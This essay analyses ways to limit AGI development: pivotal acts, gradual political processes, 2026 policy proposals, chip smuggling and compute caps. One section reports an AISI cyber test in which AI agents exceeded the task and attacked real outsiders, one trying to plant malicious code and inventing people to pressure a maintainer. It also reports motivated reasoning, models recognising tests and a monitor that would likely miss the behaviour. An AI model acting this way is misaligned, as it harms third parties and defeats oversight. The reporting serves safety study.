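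Time pressure can also come from inside the project. Even if a first, limited AI permanently shuts down all competing projects, its controllers may still feel they have to launch a second, fully autonomous AI soon. They might fear losing office, their alliance might be about to break up, or the public might be demanding cures that only the stronger system could find. They would then have to choose the second AI's goals in a hurry. In one thought experiment, a worldwide vote picks a goal that seems fair and makes nearly everyone happy, but humanity dies out over a few dozen generations because nobody noticed a flaw in the goal in time.

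Some pivotal acts involve no enforcement. In one old example, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 190 years to work on alignment in one ordinary week. If they succeeded, the odds of a good outcome would improve greatly, but somebody would still have to persuade or force every other project to use their solution.

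### Testing the premise that the enforcer is aligned

The enforcement plan assumes an aligned AI, so misbehaviour by today's models can't refute it directly, but it can show how hard it would be to build such an AI and to know that one had succeeded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. An enforcer would have to respect limits on whom it may attack, and AISI ran a relevant test in July 2026.

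AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents went outside the task in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

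The test conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had told any of them to deceive. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The test had no monitor of its own, so it was general security monitoring that caught them.

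In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. To test how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulator with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

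The same model, given the same evidence, usually gave the right answer when the researchers just asked whether an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared showed this gap between what they said and what they did. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but found none for thinking he was real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, although their evidence for that cause is indirect.

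Of the methods in *AGI and Lock-in*, asking a fresh copy for its judgement looks promising, because Mythos 5 was much better at judging the attack than at acting well. But the copy doing the work would have to stop and ask, then obey the answer. Voting among the working copies would have achieved nothing, because their errors were not random, and with 16 edits every copy went ahead. An enforcer ordered to find secret AGI projects might similarly rationalise classing a hospital's data centre as one if that let it finish the job.

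Anthropic's later models did better, but among the OpenAI models that AISI tested, each newer one did worse. In a wider evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outside party:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
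| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 reflected better alignment or recognition of the test, because the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet.

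All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, mostly simulated ones, and relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. It casts doubt on the methods anyone would use to confirm that an enforcer was safe, though it doesn't show that alignment is impossible. Finnveden and colleagues would test an AI in simulated emergencies, but we would learn less from this if the AI could recognise the simulations. They would also read its thoughts, which can mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

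The plan also needs more political will when the AI's alignment is in doubt. A president might let an AI disable foreign data centres if engineers could prove that it would affect nothing else. Approving the plan would be much harder if they could offer only a test result, because the AI may have known it was being tested.

### The will a pivotal act needs all at once

A successful pivotal act would not need most of the political will that other limits depend on, and which fades over time. Nobody would have to renew it after an election or fund inspectors each year. The enforcer would respond to breaches itself, so no government would have to choose between imposing sanctions and ignoring a breach. Lobbying by companies such as Nvidia would not weaken enforcement, and chip owners would not have to consent to it.

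All the political will would instead be needed when the AI is installed. The people in control of the AI must be ready to attack property around the world, probably illegally, and to trust the system on incomplete evidence. Enough of their staff must go along with it. Their own government must approve, fail to notice or be unable to intervene. The leaders of nuclear-armed rivals, who may learn of the attacks while they are happening, must decide not to retaliate, unless the AI can stop them.

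These people would also have to be ready during the short period when the act is possible. If Yudkowsky is right that this period lasts two years, and there is a 10% chance each year that those in control are willing to act, the chance that they act in time is $1-0.9^2$, or 19%. The lock in the earlier example needed only ordinary support in one year out of three. Delay makes the act harder, because after two years the enforcer may have to overcome five other groups with AIs of similar power.

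Very few people might have to agree to the plan, which is its main advantage for those who have given up on governments. A dozen people at one company might reach a decision in a week that two parliaments would not reach in ten years. A government could try to make the decision more legitimate by passing a law in advance that sets out when the enforcer may act and who gives the order. But it would have to pass that law while the danger was still hypothetical, and a later government could repeal it before the AI was ready.

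## The case for building political support through a gradual process

Supporters of a gradual process think that people can build the political will for a limit on AGI over several years. In their view, chip features and inspections are tools for carrying out a decision that governments have to make first. A plan that needs only a dozen willing people appeals to anyone who has given up on governments, which these supporters have not done.

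In *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre puts the political decision before the technical controls. The United States and China, at least, would each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. They would then sign an agreement that let them check on each other, and hardware controls would make cheating harder. Aguirre expects the decision to come from either intense campaigning or a fairly serious disaster caused by AI, and hopes it will be the campaigning.

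Aguirre's limits also start out loose. Developers would report the compute behind every model above $10^{25}$ FLOP, at first with good-faith quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof. The cap would begin at $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty, and governments could adjust it. A government that would never sign MIRI's draft might accept this, but it would get less safety. Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to stop dangerous AGI unless the cap is quite low, so he adds legal liability and licensing.

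### An outcome without a single act

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, the change that would make the world safe, from the pivotal act or process that brings it about. He thinks a process shared among many institutions is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because no one alarms everyone else by preparing to change the world alone. He does not predict that such a process will succeed.

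He envisions a shared "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would use bursts of energy to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents.

Critch offers this only as an illustration, but building it would require several parties to agree. Suppose the network needs an emitter beside a data centre in Malaysia. The owner must accept a device that can destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the Malaysian government must allow it. Somebody has to decide what counts as a rogue AI and who pays for a false alarm. If Malaysia refuses, the other countries must either accept a gap in the network or force Malaysia to close it.

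Yudkowsky pressed this point in the comments, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are scary, and that a vague plan only sounds less scary. Another commenter doubted that the network could be secure, because software that recognises rogue AI would have to be complex and regularly updated, which would probably make it hackable too.

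These are good objections to the emitters, but they are weaker against a process that works through the chip supply, where Aguirre thinks checking compliance would take the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. Yudkowsky is still right that any such plan must specify what happens to a country that refuses. Dividing the work among many institutions may not reduce total coercion by much, but it changes who authorises the coercion, since each government can enforce the limit at home under its own laws and only the holdouts would face pressure from abroad.

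### Where the will could come from

AI companies are a more promising source of political support than their lobbying suggests. Suppose that delaying a new model by three months costs a company 10% of its revenue if its rivals press on, but only 1% if they all wait. Its chief executive would be foolish to delay alone but might still support a law requiring every company to delay. A process that would bind rivals too can therefore turn some of its likely opponents into supporters. It would do less to win over chip sellers, who lose sales either way.

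Employees have leverage because companies compete for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but a recent case fits his account. Anthropic gave outside evaluators employee-like access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The White House had also called for outside evaluators by then, so recruitment may have had little to do with OpenAI's decision.

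Evidence of danger can win support from people who had no position on AGI. In September 2026 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. The letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), was signed by Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies as well as AI safety organisations. The signatories wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards.

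Voters are harder to count on. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the view that the November midterms showed voters were "unhappy about AI", but the worries he lists range from mass unemployment to cyberattacks to extinction. Someone who fears losing their job may want retraining or a tax but have no interest in a cap on training runs.

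Small agreements could make larger ones easier. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would not restrain either country, but officials who have used it to discuss one accident will know whom to call about the next, and they may find it easier to agree on what an inspector should look for. Domestic regulation could also make international agreements easier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier scenario put international coordination first. A government that already has inspectors in its companies' data centres would at least know what foreign inspectors would see there.

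### Getting ready for a peak

Even if built gradually, political will would probably still come in bursts, as it has for chip controls. A majority frightened by an accident may break up before it agrees on a bill, so the measures should be prepared beforehand.

If the majority lasts nine months, drafting a law takes six, and the new agency needs another eighteen to write its rules and hire inspectors, inspections will start more than a year after the majority has gone. By then the agency will have heard mainly from the companies it regulates. If the draft, the inspectors and a register of large chip clusters already exist, the limit could be working by the second month. Opponents would then need a majority to repeal it. Companies that had already paid to comply would have less to gain from repeal, and some might want new competitors to face the same expense.

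The November 2026 rule on rented chips fits this pattern. For about a year before the Nvidia scandal, the government had been considering whether to close that gap. The Commerce Department published a detailed rule within days of Huang's resignation, so officials had probably done much of the work already.

Preparation also takes political will, but much less, because hiring engineers to test a location check doesn't require any company to give up its next model. AI company employees asked for roughly this kind of preparation in July 2026.

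### Statements and commitments in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not promise to use it, so ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their position. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

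The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is weak evidence of political will if that means readiness to make sacrifices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as one page that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent. In a leaked share prospectus reported that week, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

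The November proposals would be more burdensome for the companies. Amodei's outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier, which means controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. The speed limit might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

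In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, has the details). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places, its perplexity is

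$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. The companies could agree not to go below some perplexity until they had shown their safeguards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also offered to collaborate. The leading companies have begun to argue about how to measure a limit, but they have not agreed to one.

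Six countries and ten companies also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

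Three bills in Congress come closest to imposing binding requirements, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

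| 2026 proposal | What would have to happen before it bound anyone |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The US government takes it up and other states join in |
| White House accord, September | Congress or an agency turns it into a rule |
| Paris Call, November | Signatories agree on limits and pass laws |
| Guterres's framework, November | States negotiate and ratify it |
| Amodei's principles, November | Congress passes a law |
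| OpenAI's capability limits, November | Rival companies agree on a measure and a threshold |
| The three bills, December | Both houses pass one and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto |

Some American states already have binding AI laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which falls far short of capping what they may build.

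The political change in 2026 was mostly in which proposals were considered acceptable. A bipartisan draft that Trahan co-wrote in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of December's three bills overrides stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unless Congress passes the December bills this month, they will lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to start again.

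Trump is the least predictable part of this process. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later he hosted the accord. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Yet his Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That requirement is firmer than anything in the accord, and it came about two months later.

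### Too slow, badly written or too narrow

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrates the first objection by comparing political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, for example, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in September 2028. By then, at Barnett's lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, developers would need only about a fifth as much compute for the same capability.

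Supporters can reply that some parts of a gradual process move faster than others. The same bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. Aguirre proposes liability as an interim measure, because courts can hold developers responsible for harm before regulators write detailed standards. A modest early limit might also give governments more time to pass a stricter one. None of this helps much if Yudkowsky's two-year figure is right and governments take those two years to pass the first modest limit.

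A rush of support can also produce a bad law. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it even harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Congress rarely returns to a subject it thinks it has dealt with, so passing a weak law could use up the chance to pass a strong one.

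Here the process corrected itself, at least in part. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, within four days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Advocates could object quickly because they had a stronger text to compare it with. This is another reason to draft laws before a crisis, since there might not be four days for objections in the week after a disaster.

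The absence of China and the United States from the Paris Call illustrates the last objection. An agreement among leading companies does not bind a state that stays outside it, and MIRI's researchers thought an American pause alone might gain only about six months. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips, so that the United States is able to slow down. But the controls make coordination harder, because they are one reason Beijing is suspicious. Supporters of a gradual process can fairly say that six months is still useful for negotiating, and that most countries outside an agreement would have to buy their chips from companies inside it. The second point will weaken as China's own chipmakers improve.

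### Many actors, if they can each hold the limit

A gradual process needs political will for much longer than a pivotal act does, through several elections in several countries. But it can draw on more actors, including state governments. President Trump could revoke the 2023 executive order on AI on his own, but not a Californian law, so it matters whether a federal bill overrides state laws.

Adding more actors makes a limit more likely to last only if the remaining supporters can maintain it when others withdraw. Suppose five governments each have a 90% chance, independently, of still supporting the limit in ten years. The limit has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of lasting if it needs all five, but about a 99% chance if any three are enough.

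Limits on what happens inside data centres are mostly fragile, since a single country with 100,000 chips can leave the agreement and start a dangerous training run. Limits on the supply of new chips are sturdier. As long as making advanced chips requires both Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, either government could keep restricting supply after the other had stopped. But the two governments' decisions are not independent, because both rely on American protection, and a US president who wanted the limit gone could press them both to drop it.

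## Does politics or technology fail first?

A limit on compute can survive political opposition and still stop working, because chips spread and developers learn to do more with fewer of them. If this usually happens before governments lose interest, using technical lock-in to replace political will would mostly preserve limits that no longer work.

Political failure, as before, means that officials relax a control or stop enforcing it while it still works. A failure counts as technical only if officials fully enforce the control and developers can still build what it was meant to prevent.

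The US executive order of 2023 failed politically first, when a new order revoked it. Had it survived, its reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would probably have failed technically soon afterwards, unless officials had lowered it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. This was only a reporting rule, and the figures come from one company, but few compute thresholds are old enough to allow even this comparison.

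### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is partly a political failure, although it looks like a technical one because the rule stays in force and the chips still get through. The number that get through depends partly on how many inspectors a government pays for, which is a political decision.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all. It discounts doubtful allegations, then scales up the total to account for undetected cases. If investigators detect 25% of smuggled chips, its central guess, every 100 known chips imply 400 smuggled chips.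 At 80% they imply 125, and at 10% they imply 1,000. Epoch AI based that guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

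The two methods produced medians of 530,000 and 700,000 chips. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at around 140,000, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is close to it. This agreement is limited confirmation, because Epoch AI built its dealer method on CNAS's. Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving.

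At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang said "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since a seller has strong reasons to deny it, but it doesn't show the scale.

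The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to classify a leak as a political or technical failure. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000 in its data centres. If the other 50,000 or so went to China, an agency with enough staff and backing could probably have noticed sooner, which would make the leak a political failure. Smuggling a few chips in a suitcase would be closer to a technical failure, because no government can search every suitcase.

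Most of the alleged volume is of the first kind. The missing Megaspeed chips and the chips in a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro make up nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. Large schemes are easier to discover, though, so the list may leave out many small ones.

Enforcement also has to keep up with the profits. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who resells at $m$ times the purchase price, and loses a fraction $p$ of shipments, breaks even when

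$$(1-p)\,m=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{m}.$$

Leaving aside the risk of prison and smugglers' other expenses, customs officers would have to intercept a third of shipments at the lower price and half at the higher one. Stricter controls make chips scarcer and more expensive in China, so they require a larger enforcement budget just to keep smuggling at the same level.

How much chip smuggling matters depends on the purpose of the control. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, so the United States can keep a large lead despite them. The same smuggling would do far more to undermine a worldwide cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the figure in MIRI's draft treaty. About 1,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of the smuggled stock, could complete a forbidden run in a month.

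### Chips made in China

China could also escape the controls by making its own chips. Chinese suppliers shipped 41% of the AI chips sold in the country in 2025 and Nvidia shipped 55%, according to IDC figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34%, while Huawei alone reached 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

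Those shares exaggerate the technical failure. They are based on the number of chips, not their power, and they can rise without China making any more. Suppose Chinese firms sell 800,000 chips every half-year, and Nvidia's sales fall from 1.2 million to 680,000. The Chinese share rises from 40% to 54%, even though Chinese output is unchanged and buyers have fewer chips overall. Nvidia actually shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes its difficulties to Beijing's promotion of local chips as well as to American restrictions.

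The gap in computing power is still very large. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models in July.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. To get near 4% of Nvidia's output, Huawei has to use stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. So the technical barrier depends partly on the political will to keep foreign memory away from Huawei. Chinese memory production should grow by 2030, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to be three or four years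 behind Nvidia's at that point.

### What a fixed cap permits after a few years

Better algorithms threaten a cap on training runs more than extra chips do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then described a model's capability $C$ in terms of its training compute $F$:

$$C=k\ln F+b.$$

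Here $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. Ho and colleagues estimated $\Delta b$ at 0.297 and $k$ at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

The value of $k$ came from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the resulting estimates ranged from no gain to a factor of 50. The central estimate was about 9 when only the models with the best algorithms for their time were included.

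Suppose a treaty fixes the cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and take a $10^{26}$ run as a rough stand-in for today's strong models. The cap allows a hundredth of that. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a run at the cap catches up after

$$t=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

| Yearly factor $g$ | Years until a $10^{24}$ run matches a $10^{26}$ run of today | Cap needed after three years to hold capability at the original level |
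|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | $3.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP |
| 6 | 2.6 | $4.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP |
| 9 | 2.1 | $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP |
| 50 | 1.2 | $8\times10^{18}$ FLOP |

At the central estimate, even a cap that everyone obeys would permit models as capable as those a $10^{26}$ run produces today in less than one presidential term. Ho and colleagues also found that frontier capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms could supply about 0.3 units even with compute held fixed. Freezing compute might therefore slow progress by slightly less than half.

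Some of the strongest models may need more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take, and guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 might have taken $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP. That would lengthen the 2.6 years to 3.2.

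A low cap might also hold for longer than the table suggests, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. Developers under a cap of $10^{24}$ would miss part of that gain. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every size because they lacked the data to test whether it varies.

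### Banning the research or lowering the cap

Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress, and even an imperfectly enforced ban on research could cause a long delay. If a ban cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2, it would take 6.6 years for a training run at the cap to match a $10^{26}$ run with today's algorithms. At a factor of 1.2, it would take 25 years.

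A ban on new training methods is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips and compare the total with the factory's records, but a new method may be a page of mathematics in somebody's notebook, and there is no known total to check against. Much of the work looks like ordinary programming, and some of it needs only small experiments. A leaked method also does wider damage than a smuggled chip, because anyone who reads it online can use it. MIRI's draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and a list of approved methods, all of which need cooperation from people who may think the ban is foolish.

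Davidson's point helps somewhat. If researchers can confirm certain methods only in very large runs, a cap on training already prevents them from confirming those methods. They could still confirm methods that work at small scale, which help a covert project most.

The alternative is to keep lowering the cap. At a factor of 6 a year, it would have to fall to $1.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP after one year and $2.8\times10^{22}$ after two. Each cut would ban people from doing something that was legal the year before and that they had bought equipment to do. Officials would have to justify the size of the cut with estimates of the yearly factor that run from 1 to 50, and opponents would quote the low end. So each cut would need new political will, even if nobody wanted to abolish the cap.

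A treaty could avoid the yearly fight over the cap by setting the reductions in advance. But if it lowers the cap sixfold each year and the reduction needed is twelvefold, the cap will be 32 times too loose after five years. If the reduction needed is only threefold, the cap will be 32 times too strict, and companies will have a fair argument for scrapping it.

Another option is to limit a measure closer to capability, such as perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist proposed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the AI evaluator METR who thinks this is "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the acceleration comes from efficiency. But Kaplan points out that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could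 stop at the perplexity limit and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning.

Even a government with unlimited political will would eventually struggle to enforce the original limit. If the factor stays at 6, after about five years a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP would match one of $10^{24}$ today. A single H100 could complete that run in three days, so the government would have to police individual chips. Extrapolating that far down is risky for the reasons Davidson gives, but it shows what a purely technical failure would look like.

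### Who gains from efficiency

More efficient training helps leaders as well as those trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, by which more actors can reach a given capability, from a performance effect, by which every actor gets more from the compute it already has. Suppose a leader can use $10^{26}$ FLOP for training and a follower can use $10^{24}$. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, then after 2.6 years the follower can build what the leader builds today, and the leader, with the same compute, can build what would take $10^{28}$ FLOP today.

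The outlook for export controls is fairly reassuring, because the leader stays ahead and meets each new danger first, with a couple of years to study it and prepare defences. A global cap removes that lead time, because everyone at the cap reaches a dangerous capability at about the same time.

The cap delays the danger. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the leader's compute also grew at that rate, in about 1.7 years it could build a model that would take $10^{28}$ FLOP with today's algorithms. Developers limited to $10^{24}$ FLOP would need about 5.1 years. The cap therefore delays such a model by nearly three and a half years, if algorithms improve equally fast in both cases, but many developers could then build it at about the same time.

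Followers can also skip some of the training. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model benefits from compute that its own FLOP count leaves out. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate partly for this reason. Models trained with about a hundred times as much compute as a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would allow already exist, and developers could distill from them. Companies can make this harder by blocking suspicious customers, but not once a model's weights are public. A government could regulate whether weights are published, but it couldn't recall them afterward.

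### Which failure comes first

For American export controls, politics has failed first. Washington reversed its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip within months and later opened a path for exports of the stronger H200, while Huawei was still producing a small fraction of Nvidia's compute. The controls could have held China back if officials had kept them strict. Smuggling is the best evidence that the technology failed first, but the largest known cases involved tens of thousands of chips, which better-funded inspectors would have had a reasonable chance of finding.

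A fixed global cap could fail politically or technically first. In the earlier example, each year had a 40% chance of being hostile, so a law that opponents could repeal in a single hostile year would last about 2.5 years on average. A $10^{24}$ cap would permit the equivalent of today's $10^{26}$ models after about 2.6 years, at a factor of 6 per year. The lock that took three hostile years in a row to undo would last about 24 years on average, but its cap would still be out of date after 2.6. A lock without a way to lower the cap therefore mostly replaces a political failure with a technical one.

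Each kind of failure also makes the other happen sooner. When officials relax a control, buyers stock up, and smugglers who go unpunished learn which routes work. Policy swings give Beijing a reason to rely on Chinese suppliers. TrendForce cites a Chinese plan to spend about two trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of the core technology. If Chinese buyers no longer want American chips, a ban on selling them will achieve little.

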